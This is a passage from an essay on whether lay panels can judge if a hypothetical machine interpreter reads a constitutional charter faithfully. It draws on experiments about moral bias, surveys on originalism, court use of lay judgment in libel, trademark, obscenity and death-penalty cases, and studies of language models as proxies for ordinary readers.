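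The effect also appeared among students who believed their policy preferences had not influenced their decisions. So officials could not identify the affected panellists by asking them whether they had been impartial, even if every panellist answered sincerely.

The influence of moral judgment also differs between societies. Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, ran a survey experiment in fifteen countries, which together with a second study involved 5,794 people. People mainly tended to follow a rule's letter over its spirit, so approval again shifted judgments without replacing the text. But this tendency was markedly weaker in some countries, because moral appraisals influenced people more there. The charter's officials therefore cannot learn from figures for Ireland or for English-speaking internet users how large the effect would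 be among their own citizens, especially eighty years on.

### Making panellists less partial

The results on question wording suggest that officials could take the simple precaution of asking panellists separately whether they approve of a ruling. Panellists may then take the question about fidelity to be asking for something else. Struchiner and colleagues explain their finding this way, drawing on Grice's idea that people in conversation avoid repeating information they have already given. The precaution would not fully remove the influence of approval, since Flanagan and colleagues asked about blame separately and still found some effect.

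Officials could also use the second answer to compare panellists who approved of a ruling with those who did not. If most of the people who disliked a ruling still called it faithful, their verdict would be harder to dismiss as mere approval of the result. A close match between the two answers would be harder to interpret, because some panellists may approve of a ruling because they think it is faithful. Officials could learn more by giving different panels the same ruling about different detainees, one sympathetic and one not, much as Macleod did when he reversed the moral valence of a firing. If the verdicts differed, something other than the meaning of "hearing" would be affecting them.

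Time to think also helps. Flanagan and colleagues gave some of 359 online participants four seconds to answer and made the others wait fifteen seconds, reread the story and write a short explanation. When a person had broken only the wording, participants called it a violation in 52% of the hurried answers and 67% of the slower ones. When the person had defeated only the purpose, the figures were 43% and 26%. Because these changes came together, rereading or having to give reasons may have helped more than the extra seconds. A panel could easily provide time, rereading and written reasons. The effect may not keep growing over a day of deliberation, and even the slower group excused plain breaches of the wording in about a third of their answers.

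In three experiments, Pryor asked some lay people and law students to think "like a judge". They followed their own preferences less than the comparison groups did, and even a little legal training made people much more responsive to the instruction. In another experiment, however, an unpleasant, legally irrelevant image influenced people who were thinking like judges as much as it influenced the others. The instruction seems to reduce the influence of preferences that people know they should put aside, but not of a mood they haven't noticed.

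Incentives have had mixed results. Politics still affected the law students in the tax experiment, even though they had an incentive to choose the ruling that the legal evidence best supported. In a game run by Hannikainen and colleagues, two players who could not communicate kept more closely to a rule's literal meaning when they had an incentive to give the same answer. This makes sense if people disagree about morality but can all see the same words, because the literal meaning is then the easiest answer to coordinate on.

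A panel could copy the game by rewarding members for matching one another. This would probably produce more agreement and less moralising, but the members would be agreeing on the words' present literal meaning. Even completely impartial panellists could agree on the wrong sense of "twenty dollars". All of these measures make a panel more attentive to the text, but they improve its judgment of fidelity only when the present reading is close to the original one.

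### What the public thinks a faithful reading is

The researchers in these experiments decided what would count as following a rule. Panellists would bring their own ideas about what makes a constitutional ruling faithful, and surveys suggest that those ideas would differ. The legal scholar Donald Drakeman commissioned an online survey of 1,003 Americans in July 2012, which he reports in *What's the Point of Originalism?*. He asked whether the Supreme Court should rule according to what the Constitution meant as originally written or what it means in current times. Sixty percent chose the original meaning and 40% chose the current one.

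He then asked the 40% what the Court should do with evidence of the original meaning. Of these, 79% wanted it to be one factor among several, 18% wanted it only as historical background, and 3% would have ignored it. Together with the people who had chosen the original meaning at the start, the 79% bring the share of the sample who wanted it to play some part to more than 90%. That share includes both people who would follow the original meaning whatever the result and people who would merely take it into account.

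The split between original and current meaning depends a good deal on the wording of the question. Among earlier polls that Drakeman cites, a 2005 Fox News poll of registered voters found 47% for what the framers meant and 36% for what the Constitution means in today's world. A Quinnipiac poll in July 2008 offered a starker choice, and 40% chose considering only the authors' original intentions while 52% chose considering "changing times and current realities". A 2010 *Washington Post*, Kaiser and Harvard survey, with almost the same question as Drakeman's, found 50% for original meaning and 46% for current meaning, the reverse of the result for the same question in 2005. All these figures are at least fourteen years old and come from one country, so they are better evidence of a divided public than of the size of each side today.

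Drakeman also asked which sources the Court should use to find the original meaning. He asked everyone except those who had said that original meaning should have no influence.

| Source of original meaning | Court should consider it | Most important source |
|---|---|---|
| What the framers intended | 72% | 66% |
| Dictionaries of the time | 50% | 13% |
| How a hypothetical, reasonably well-informed ratifier would have understood it | 45% | 13% |
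| How average American voters of the time understood it | 36% | 8% |

The case for a lay panel rests on how ordinary readers understood the text, but the ordinary people in Drakeman's survey ranked that understanding last. Most preferred the framers' intentions, a standard that most originalist scholars have given up. Drakeman thinks scholars should take note, because the Court has no army and depends on persuading the public that it reads the Constitution properly. His argument is about which reasons people will accept. Neither it nor the survey ranking shows whether the framers' intentions or voters' understanding determines the Constitution's meaning.

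The survey raises a practical problem for a panel, however. Suppose that twelve panellists divide as Drakeman's sample did. About seven want the original meaning and five the current one, and about five of the seven look mainly to the founders' intentions. Suppose also that historians have established that the founders privately intended hearings to take place before a person. They have also established that the public of the time understood a "hearing" as any occasion for answering a charge before whoever, or whatever, had the power to decide it, and that people today use the word the same way. The five panellists who look to intentions vote that the machine's ruling is unfaithful, and the other seven vote that it is faithful, so the ruling passes by seven to five.

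All twelve panellists agreed about every fact, and none let approval sway their vote, so the count reflected how many held each theory of interpretation. A different twelve people could have reversed the result without anyone learning anything new about the word "hearing". A unanimous vote could also hide the problem, if panellists answering different questions happened to reach the same answer.

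Officials could avoid some of this by defining fidelity for the panel, preferably in terms set out in the charter. Telling panellists to think like judges would not be enough, because judges also disagree about interpretation. Panellists might not follow even a clear definition. One who believes that the founders' intentions matter most may keep considering them after an official has told her to consider only what the public understood.

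People also may not hold their theories of interpretation very firmly. Drakeman concedes that support for originalism might weaken if the original meaning led to a very unpopular result. He quotes Jamal Greene, Nathaniel Persily and Stephen Ansolabehere, who compared people's answers about originalism with their answers about particular outcomes. They found some support for sceptics who suspect that part of the public likes the label but does not "mean it" when faced with its implications. The Irish students who followed a rule-maker's purpose only when it was good behaved much as those sceptics would predict. If a majority favours the framers' intentions in general but drops them when they are distasteful, approval affects verdicts in a second way, by influencing which theory people apply.

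### Courts that people trust to agree with them

People's views of courts show a related pattern. In autumn 2010, just before the American midterm elections, the law professors Fontana and Braman studied how people decide which institution should settle a constitutional issue. The results supported their prediction that people would judge an institution's competence by whether they expected its decision to support their worldview. People who thought the Supreme Court was the right body to decide thought so partly because they expected to like its decision.

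A panel that has reviewed a machine's rulings for years could come to trust it in the same way, whatever its members think of machine judges in general. If the machine has usually given them the results they wanted, they may conclude that it reads the charter well and check its next ruling less closely. Such trust would be hard to distinguish from trust the machine had earned by being right.

Rulings also influence people's opinions. Fontana and Krewson (2022), in *The Costs of Policy Legitimation*, found that people who learned the Supreme Court had upheld an affirmative action policy became more likely to think the policy both constitutional and desirable. Fontana and Krewson think the Court has only weak power to win support for a policy this way. Fontana and Braman found a different reaction to a Supreme Court decision, in which people's beliefs about the constitutional issue became more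 extreme, but neither reaction involves learning what the text means.

So a panellist who hears the machine's ruling before she is asked about the clause may agree with it partly because it has already been made, or may react against it. Officials could reduce this effect by asking panellists how they would decide the case before telling them the machine's answer. That would not reduce the influence of earlier rulings that the panellists have known all their lives.

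### Whether experts would do better

Defenders of lay review can reply that legal experts can be biased too. A biased panel can still be worth having, as long as it is better than the available alternatives or makes different mistakes from them.

Kahan and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, made the most direct comparison. They gave problems of statutory interpretation to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The judges were as culturally divided as the public over issues such as climate change and legalising marijuana, but neither their interpretations of the statutes nor the lawyers' followed their cultural values. The public's interpretations did, and the law students were only modestly less biased.

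On this evidence, a panel of judges would be better than a lay panel at keeping politics out of a reading. Hannikainen and colleagues found something similar for moral judgments, which legal experts were more inclined than lay people to disregard entirely. The law students' results suggest that a few years of classes are not enough, which is a reason to doubt that a short training course would fix a lay panel. These results are also in slight tension with Pryor's finding about small amounts of training, although Pryor measured how people responded to an instruction and Kahan and colleagues did not.

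Kahan and colleagues think that professional judgment, not careful reasoning, provides the protection. Judges do reason more carefully than average. In one sample, 250 state judges averaged 1.23 on a short test of reflective thinking, against about 0.65 for the general public. But people who score well on such tests are often more polarised on contested political issues, apparently because they are better at finding reasons for what their group already believes. This complicates the case for giving panellists time to reflect. Reflection weakened the effect of moral appraisal on judgments of whether someone had broken a no-shoes rule, but it might not weaken the effect of political loyalty, and could even help a panellist defend that loyalty.

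On this account, experienced judges have learned to recognise kinds of case. Strong chess players recognise promising positions because they have seen thousands of them, and doctors recognise likely diseases from a pattern of symptoms. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called this skill in lawyers "situation sense" and used it to explain why they so often agree about what the law requires even when its formal rules leave the answer open.

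Some of what sways the public also sways experts. *Experimental Jurisprudence* (Tobia, 2022) describes an experiment in which Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde asked professional judges about a mayor who builds a road knowing that it will harm the environment and saying he does not care. The judges agreed more strongly that he harmed it "intentionally" when animals would die than when the work would merely disturb them, though his attitude was the same in both versions. Tobia notes that this need not be a bias, because the ordinary idea of acting intentionally may depend on how bad the outcome is. Pryor found that laughter during oral argument helped predict Supreme Court justices' votes, even after he allowed for political and strategic factors.

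Other evidence about judges is harder to interpret. Richard Redding and N. Dickon Reppucci gave judges and law students research on whether the death penalty deters crime. In both groups, existing opinions were related to whether they treated the research as decisive for the penalty's constitutionality. Only the students' opinions influenced whether they thought a court should admit the research as evidence. Kahan and colleagues point out that the constitutional question involves moral considerations that are a legitimate part of the law, so judges who disagreed about it were not necessarily biased. They raise a similar doubt about an experiment by Andrew Wistrich and others, in which judges favoured a medical marijuana user with bone cancer over one with occasional mild seizures. The statute covered "serious or debilitating" conditions, so the judges may simply have applied its words.

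Experts can also conceal what moved them. Drakeman gives the example of Justice Wiley Rutledge, who dissented in *Everson v. Board of Education* (1947), a case about public money for taking children to school. In a private memorandum, Rutledge told the other justices that the case was really a fight by Catholic schools for public funds. His published opinion left this out and relied on James Madison's campaign for religious liberty in Virginia. He later told a friend that the Virginia history was "admirable" for not mentioning a particular sect. Officials learn less from a lay panel that votes without giving reasons than from a judicial opinion, but an opinion full of founding history does not prove that the history decided the case.

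The bigger difficulty with an expert panel is its experts' training. Judges in the study by Kahan and colleagues had learned their patterns from a legal system run by many people who often disagreed. Under the charter, lawyers would learn theirs largely from eighty years of the machine's rulings. They might be indifferent to politics and still see each new case as they had learned to from those rulings. Lay panellists have absorbed some of the same rulings but studied them much less, so their mistakes are more likely to differ from the machine's.

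Whether those mistakes matter depends partly on whether the panellists share them. Taxes swayed liberal and conservative students in opposite directions, so such effects would partly cancel out on a politically balanced panel. Cruelty to a guide dog sways nearly everyone the same way, so a larger or better-balanced panel would not correct for it. If the public is divided over machine hearings, officials can recruit from both sides. But if eighty years of quick, even-handed automated tribunals have made almost everyone comfortable with them, the panel will lean towards the machine's ruling however its members are chosen.

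## How courts already use lay judgment, as evidence of meaning and of current values

Courts already rely on lay people who may care about the result, as the charter's officials would. English and American courts use lay judgment, or a judge's idea of it, to decide what an ordinary word covers, what a newspaper story conveys and whether a name is a brand. American courts also ask juries what their community tolerates and whether a murderer should be sentenced to death. In *Sprague* and *Heller* the justices only described how a voter would read the Constitution, but in several of these areas lay people's actual answers count.

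The question asked mainly determines whether an answer is evidence of meaning or of current values. The table compares the questions courts ask in six areas of law.

| Area of law | Question | Who answers | What the answer is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting behaviour (England) | Was this behaviour "insulting"? | Magistrates or a jury | How people now use the word |
| Libel (England) | What would these words convey to an ordinary reader? | A judge, sometimes followed by a jury | What readers understood when the words appeared |
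| Trademarks (US) | Is this name a brand or a kind of product? | Consumers in a survey, alongside other evidence | What the name means to buyers now |
| Obscenity (US) | Would an average person here find that this appeals to a prurient interest in sex? | A jury | What the community tolerates now |
| Death sentences (US) | Should this person live or die? | A jury | What people now think a murderer deserves |
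| Patents (US) | What does this term mean in this patent? | A judge | How the document as a whole uses the term |

### Ordinary words and ordinary readers

During the 1971 Wimbledon tournament, Dennis Brutus walked onto a tennis court, blew a whistle and handed out leaflets against South African apartheid. Police charged him with insulting behaviour likely to cause a breach of the peace. As Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *Brutus v Cozens* (2014) recounts, a magistrate dismissed the charge because the behaviour was not insulting. A higher court disagreed, and took "insulting" to include behaviour that shows contempt for other people's rights. In July 1972 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, sided with the magistrate. It held that the meaning of an ordinary English word is a question of fact, so magistrates or jurors should apply the word as they understand it, without a judge's definition.

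This is a helpful precedent for a lay panel. A machine interpreter that defined "hearing" as any chance to submit information to a decision-maker would replace an ordinary word with its own definition, much as the higher court did. But the magistrate's answer combined what "insulting" means with how it applied to Brutus, and someone who sympathised with the protest might have been less willing to call it insulting.

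The rule also makes inconsistent verdicts likely. If judges don't define a word, two juries can reach opposite conclusions on the same facts, and an appeal court can seldom correct either. Tobia's finding that about half of people call a canoe a vehicle suggests how easily this could happen.

English libel law also relies on how ordinary people understand words, but often without asking them. Courts consider what a publication would convey to an "ordinary reasonable reader". According to *Morgan v Odhams Press Ltd* (House of Lords, 1971), this reader is a layman who draws implications much more readily than a lawyer.

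In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), the House of Lords held that before a libel jury decides what words meant to an ordinary reader, a judge must rule whether they could bear each meaning the claimants propose. Newspapers had reported that the police fraud squad was investigating a company, and one jury had awarded the company £100,000 and its chairman £17,000. All but one of the judges thought that an ordinary reader would not infer guilt from news of an inquiry. The size of the award suggests that the jurors, who were ordinary readers themselves, may have inferred guilt.

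Judges also disagree with one another about what this reader would understand. In *Stocker v Stocker* (2019), the UK Supreme Court considered a Facebook post in which a woman wrote of her former husband, "He tried to strangle me." The trial judge consulted dictionary definitions and decided that she was accusing him of trying to kill her. The Court of Appeal said that dictionaries play no part in finding the ordinary meaning, but it thought the judge had used them only as a check (Wilson, *Supreme Court considers social media defamation*, 2019). The Supreme Court unanimously held that the trial judge had made a legal error by starting from the dictionary, and that readers would have understood that the husband had grasped her by the throat and applied force (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2019).

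Nobody surveyed Facebook users, so the outcome depended on which judges had better imagined how those users would read the words. JUSTICE's *Stocker (Appellant) v Stocker (Respondent)* notes that an appeal court can decide the meaning afresh if the trial judge's answer was outside the range of reasonable alternatives. Under that test reasonable judges can differ, yet under libel law words have a single right meaning. Lord Justice Diplock, in a judgment quoted in *Courts to Settle upon a single meaning if disputed*, explained that damages depend on the meaning, so jurors, who in theory must be unanimous, have to agree on one. A court needs a single meaning to award damages, but settling on one does not show that readers agreed. If the charter's officials copied the rule, they would hide the disagreements among readers that Solum thinks show a text to be ambiguous.

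Of all these areas, libel comes closest to testing fidelity, because the court asks what the words conveyed when people first read them. But it usually asks within a few years, before the language has changed. Neither side in *Stocker* had to consider whether "strangle" had changed its meaning since the post. In the Wimbledon case, the word "insulting" came from a 1936 law that had been in force for 35 years, and the House of Lords still let the magistrate rely on his own sense of the word.

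### Surveys of consumers

Trademark law goes further and lets the parties survey the public. In the United States, a winemaker cannot register "wine" as a trademark, nor can any business register the generic name of what it sells, because competitors need that name too. In the US Supreme Court case *United States Patent and Trademark Office v. Booking.com B. V.* (2020), the office had refused to register "Booking.com", arguing that adding ".com" to a generic word nearly always produces another generic term, whatever consumers think.

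Eight of the nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a name is generic only if consumers understand it as the name of a class. If "Booking.com" were generic, she reasoned, a traveller might ask a friend to recommend her favourite "Booking.com" provider. The lower courts had found that consumers do not understand the name that way, and the office no longer disputed this.

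The company's evidence included a Teflon survey, in which respondents learn the difference between a brand name and a common name, then classify a list of examples. Harris, O'Rourke and Warshafsky (2020), in a brief for survey scholars, defend this type of survey as reliable. In the company's survey, 74.8% of respondents classified "Booking.com" as a brand name and 23.8% as a common name. For "Washingmachine.com", which did not correspond to any company, 33% chose brand name and 60.8% chose common name.

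Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the difference showed only that people had heard of Booking.com. He argued that a company could probably get a similar result for "Washingmachine.com" by advertising it heavily enough, without changing anything about the term itself. The majority did not reweigh the survey, because the finding about consumers was no longer in dispute.

His objection would be more serious for the charter, because the machine's rulings have in effect promoted its own reading of "hearing" to the public for eighty years.

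The question about "Washingmachine.com" is worth copying, however. A third of respondents called it a brand, though no company was behind the name, so some of the support for "Booking.com" probably came from people who would call almost any name ending in ".com" a brand. Officials could similarly mix some invented, plainly unfaithful rulings into those a panel reviews. If a third of panellists approved of these too, a favourable vote on a real ruling would be weaker evidence that the ruling was faithful.

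Besides surveys, the US Supreme Court accepts dictionaries and evidence of how consumers and competitors use a term. Ginsburg warned that surveys need careful design and interpretation, and added that a name whose meaning has changed over time may raise difficult questions. Trademark law generally favours present usage in such cases. In a 1921 dispute over the name "aspirin", Judge Learned Hand asked what buyers understood by the word, and an owner can still lose a registered trademark if it becomes the generic name of a product. Because trademark law, unlike originalism, deliberately follows changes in meaning, today's consumers are the right people to ask.

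### Juries as judges of community standards

Juries in American obscenity cases answer a question explicitly about attitudes. A jury convicted Marvin Miller of sending unsolicited, sexually explicit brochures. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the US Supreme Court set aside the judgment and announced a new test, which Teaching American History's *Miller v. California* describes as still controlling. A state can ban a work only if "the average person, applying contemporary community standards" would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex. It must also depict sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

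Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority in Miller v. California, treated what is prurient or patently offensive as essentially a question of fact. The House of Lords had also called the meaning of an ordinary word a question of fact, but the facts in Miller concern local attitudes. Burger thought it unrealistic to make people in Maine or Mississippi accept what people in Las Vegas or New York tolerate. The jurors at Miller's trial applied the standards of California. Besides their own impressions, they had testimony from a police officer who had surveyed opinion across the state.

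Burger accepted that different juries may reach different conclusions about the same material. The test should produce this result when their communities have different attitudes. Disagreement between two juries in the same town would be harder to explain, because at least one would probably be wrong about its neighbours' attitudes. Regional disagreement about original meaning cannot be defended in the same way. If panels in two cities disagreed about what "hearing" conveyed when the charter was new, they could not both be right unless the word had been ambiguous from the start.

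The US Supreme Court also limited what a community's attitudes could decide. Burger wrote that the First Amendment's basic limits on government do not vary from place to place, and that the amendment protects works of serious value whether or not a majority approves of their ideas. An originalist could accept some evidence about attitudes on similar terms. The hearing clause does not mention what the community thinks, but if the charter forbade confining anyone "in conditions the community considers degrading", the fixed meaning of that phrase would make current opinion relevant, and a panel could supply it.

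### What capital juries reveal about values

American courts have relied on lay verdicts as evidence of values most directly in death-penalty cases. The Supreme Court interprets the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishments by "evolving standards of decency", so a jury's verdict can affect what the Constitution allows in later cases if the jury represents the public.

In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), the US Supreme Court set aside William Witherspoon's death sentence because prosecutors had removed 47 potential jurors, nearly half of those called, who had doubts about the death penalty. Only five of them had said that they would never vote for it. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a jury choosing between prison and death expresses "the conscience of the community", and that a jury chosen this way could not do so. In a 1966 poll, 42% of Americans had favoured the death penalty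 for murderers and 47% had opposed it.

The Court let the conviction stand because it thought there was only weak evidence that such juries convict too readily. The same selection method could therefore bias a jury's decision about punishment without clearly biasing its decision about guilt. Similarly, officials choosing a lay panel would need to include people who dislike machine judges if they want to know whether the public approves of machine hearings. But if the question is what "hearing" means, they might reasonably leave out anyone who admits they cannot set that dislike aside, unless such people also use the word differently.

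In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the US Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to remove prospective jurors whose opposition to the death penalty would substantially impair their work at sentencing. Some capital juries therefore lack such people, so those juries' sentences probably overstate public support for executions.

On the same day in 1976, the US Supreme Court used evidence from juries in two death penalty cases with different outcomes. In *Gregg v. Georgia*, it upheld a law that let juries choose between death and a lesser sentence. The lead opinion called the jury a "significant and reliable objective index of contemporary values". In *Woodson v. North Carolina*, the Court struck down a law that made death mandatory for first-degree murder. The lead opinion noted that American jurors had long refused to convict plainly guilty people when a conviction meant certain death. Washington, D.C.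 had a mandatory death penalty until 1962, and its juries convicted in only 12 of 60 first-degree murder trials between July 1953 and February 1960.

The trial court had asked those jurors whether the defendant was guilty, but some apparently decided whether he should die instead. The conviction rate was well below the average for other crimes, though the figures don't show how many jurors did this, because some of the prosecutions may have been weak. Because these jurors were judging the penalty, their verdicts were useful evidence of their values but unreliable evidence of guilt. The wording of a question therefore does not fully control what people answer when they know what will follow from it.

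A panel would face similar pressure if it knew that finding the ruling faithful would keep the detained man locked up. Officials could reduce that pressure by asking the panel about the word before anyone was detained, or by letting its answer affect only later cases.

Even as evidence of values, verdicts can be hard to interpret. Before the 1970s, juries that could choose whether to impose death did so in fewer than 20% of cases. The lead opinion in *Woodson* took this as a sign that people thought death inappropriate for many murderers. In *Gregg*, the same three justices denied that it showed a rejection of the death penalty itself, since jurors might want to reserve it for extreme cases. These conclusions are compatible, but neither follows from the percentage alone. Similarly, a run of "yes" votes from a lay panel would not show whether its members accepted machine hearings in general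 or only in the cases they had seen.

Public approval also did not settle the constitutional question. The lead opinion in *Gregg v. Georgia* said that a punishment must respect human dignity as well as be acceptable to contemporary society. Marshall, dissenting, thought that the opinion of an informed citizenry mattered, and that Americans knew too little about the death penalty for new state laws to be conclusive. If he was right, officials would have to brief a panel even when they wanted to know only whether people approved.

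### Why judges read patents

In American courts, judges rather than juries decide what a patent's terms mean. Herbert Markman owned a patent on a system for tracking clothes through a dry cleaner's, and he sued Westview Instruments, whose system kept records of invoices but did not track the clothes. A jury found for Markman. The trial judge overrode the verdict because he read the patent's word "inventory" as including the clothes themselves. In *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that the word's meaning was for the judge to decide.

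Justice David Souter, writing for the Court, gave several reasons for having judges rather than juries interpret patents. History and precedent favoured judges. Judges are also trained to interpret documents, and are better placed to check whether an expert's definition fits the rest of the patent. And if different juries read the same patent differently, other inventors would not know what they were free to make. Patents address people skilled in a technical field, and Souter acknowledged that technical terms can need special knowledge. That need does not by itself favour judges, who, like jurors, usually lack the knowledge and have to learn the terms from expert witnesses.

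Souter said that jurors' ability to reflect community standards, which the Court wanted from the jury in *Miller*, mattered much less in this work. But "inventory" is an everyday word, and an English court following *Brutus v Cozens* might have left an everyday word in a statute to the jury.

A charter is like a patent in some of the ways that mattered to Souter. Its clauses have to fit together, and detainees in different cities should have the same rights. These are good reasons to let one interpreter make the final decision instead of a series of panels, but they don't justify ignoring what a panel says, since a judge who decides what a patent means still listens to witnesses. If Solum is right that constitutions are addressed to the public, ordinary readers are more useful witnesses to a charter's meaning than to a patent's.

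### Two questions about "hearing"

Officials who want to know what the charter's word means to the panel could ask:

> A machine with the power to release a prisoner questions him and considers his answers. No human takes part. As you normally use the word, has he had a "hearing"?

To find out whether panellists approve, they could ask:

> Should the government be allowed to confine someone after a machine has questioned him and considered his answers, if no human took part?

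A panellist can answer yes to the first question and no to the second without contradicting herself. She may think that the prisoner had a hearing but that a human should have conducted it.

The question about meaning leaves out the detained man, the machine's ruling and what will happen next, so panellists have less reason to aim for a particular outcome. Officials could also ask about two easier examples, one in which a judge listens to the prisoner in person and one in which a guard pins a notice to his cell door. Anyone who called the notice a hearing would probably be answering carelessly or using the word very loosely.

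The answers would still show only what "hearing" means now. Adding "when the charter was adopted" to the question would not solve this, because panellists with no knowledge of the period would have to guess, probably from current usage. Courts that treat lay judgment as evidence of meaning mostly avoid the problem, because they ask about recent words and the people who answer belong, or nearly belong, to the audience for those words. Their practice therefore gives more support to using a panel to find the charter's present public meaning than to using one to find its original meaning.

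## Studies of AI systems as interpreters and as stand-ins for ordinary readers

Courts that want to know how ordinary people read a word have usually relied on judges, juries or surveys. Since 2024, a few American judges have also asked a language model, an AI system that learns to produce text from an enormous number of examples. If a model's answers reliably matched how people read a phrase, the charter's officials could consult it on every ruling and might not need a lay panel.

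### Judges who asked a chatbot

James Snell, a landscaper, faced a lawsuit over an accident involving a ground-level trampoline he had installed in a client's backyard. His insurer refused to defend him, and a trial court agreed that the accident did not arise from "landscaping" as his policy used the word, as Judge Branch recounts in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). Kevin Newsom, another of the three appeal judges, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT described it as altering the visible features of an area of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, for example by planting trees or installing paths and fences.

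The answer did not decide the appeal, but Newsom wrote a separate opinion about it. Kieffaber (2026) calls him the first federal judge to propose in writing that courts use ChatGPT this way. Later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*, the court had to decide whether "physically restrained" covers someone whom a robber threatens with a gun. Newsom asked models about the phrase, but this time he suggested only that they could help judges "triangulate" ordinary meaning alongside dictionaries and other tools. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals has since used a model to test a claim about common knowledge, asking whether leaving a dog in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat would harm it.

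Newsom argued mainly that the models learn from every kind of writing, from dissertations to "gossip rags and comment threads", and can therefore predict how ordinary people use words. When he asked about "toboggan", however, ChatGPT mentioned the sled but left out the regional sense of a woollen hat. He also warned that people whose speech seldom reaches the internet may have little influence on the answers, and that litigants might search for a question that produces the answer they want. He recommended that judges publish their questions and the models' replies, a fuller disclosure than most judges make when they choose a dictionary.

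But a chatbot does not search its training text and count uses of a word. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, think models more likely imitate what people have written about words in dictionaries, textbooks and online forums. ChatGPT's answer about landscaping does resemble a dictionary entry, and it does not settle whether installing a trampoline is landscaping.

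### How closely models match lay readers

Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". The researchers asked the models whether ordinary speakers would think she was covered, and compared the models' answers with those of more than 1,300 American native speakers of English, about 30 for each dispute.

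GPT-4 came closest to the human answers. How strongly it leaned towards "covered" accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people chose "covered", and only one other model exceeded 50%. Even after the researchers chose the cut-off that best matched the human answers, GPT-4 predicted the majority's view in only 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the sculptor, whereas only 17% of people did.

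The models also changed their answers when the researchers reworded the question. The researchers asked nine versions of the question about each dispute, some of which listed "no" before "yes" or asked whether the person was *not* covered. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but it gave the same answer to all nine versions in only five disputes. Some versions would confuse people too, such as one asking whether the model disagreed that somebody was not covered. After the researchers set aside the four most troublesome versions, the models were still consistent only a third of the time. When asked the simplest version, three models gave the same answer in all 138 disputes.

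Purushothama and colleagues discuss research by Eric Martínez, who found that GPT-4 agreed with most lay people on 78% of questions taken from real cases, and on 83% where lay opinion was clear. He concluded that models can track lay consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable warning. Whether such a success rate is good enough depends on the alternative, which for the charter's officials is a panel of actual people. A small panel can also misjudge what most people think.

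Apart from GPT-4, these models had gone through little training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions. In a follow-up, Dawson Petersen and colleagues found that GPT-5, a newer model, was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but still matched human judgments poorly. *Speaking of Language* (2026) summarises this line of research similarly, reporting that the leading models are less sensitive to phrasing and show some correlation with people, but still sometimes give implausible answers to yes-or-no questions. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a model reads as people do, since a model can give the same mistaken answer every time.

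Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, reached a more favourable conclusion. He repeated three studies of lay judgment with AI models as participants, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each time, he told the model to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education, and started a new session so that it could not adjust its answer to fit earlier ones.

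In one study, people and AI models rated how negligent someone was for failing to take a precaution. People cared more about whether others usually take the precaution than about its cost, which legal textbooks emphasise. On a 21-point scale, learning that a precaution was common raised people's ratings by about 5 points, and learning that it was cheap raised them by about 1. The models' ratings rose by 9.7 and 4.4 points, so they ranked the two considerations in the same order as people did but gave both more weight.

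Another study concerned a hidden $2.99 fee that a seller had denied in person but authorised in the small print. The original researchers had asked lay people and legally trained people whether the customer had consented, whether the fee was fair and whether a court would enforce it. Five of Arbel's eight models gave average answers closer to those of the lay people, and three came closer to those of the legally trained people. With so few models, chance could easily produce that split. All eight models rated enforceability highest, then consent, then fairness. Both groups of people had given the same order, so the order does not show whose judgment the models were reproducing.

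Arbel mostly asked whether a model's answers moved in the same direction as people's when he changed a story, while Purushothama and colleagues asked whether a model could predict how people would divide over each insurance dispute, and a model can pass the first test but fail the second. Arbel also used newer models, gave them personas, and studied judgments about reasonableness instead of the scope of a word. A panel's verdict on "hearing" is closer to the insurance disputes, because officials need to know how people would answer one question, and they could not learn that from the general direction of people's thinking.

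Kruse (2026) tested word meaning directly by having GPT-4o simulate the answers of the 2,835 participants in one of Tobia's experiments. He found no statistically significant difference between the simulated answers and the real ones. This is encouraging but does not prove that the answers match on every word. Tobia published his results in 2020, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training. Kruse discusses that concern, but a stronger test would use words that researchers had not yet asked people about.

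### Too much agreement

A stand-in for a panel should also show how far people disagree, because Solum treats a public split 60 to 40 over a clause as having no single understanding of it. Models' answers tend to understate such splits. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and about half of a sample of 500 people for reasonable quantities in 25 legal settings, such as how long a traffic stop should take. The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones, but the amount of disagreement differed significantly on twenty questions, usually because the models' answers varied less. For example, when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, most models answered 24.

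The models also leaned towards the government on questions about detention. The median person thought it reasonable to hold an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, whereas the median model answer was 90 days. The median acceptable wait before a criminal trial was 6 weeks for people and 12 weeks for models. American law normally allows 90 days to remove someone after a final order, so the models may have repeated that rule instead of giving the judgment the researchers wanted. If so, a model asked under the charter what "hearing" means to ordinary people might likewise repeat the machine interpreter's rulings, and officials would mistake this for independent support.

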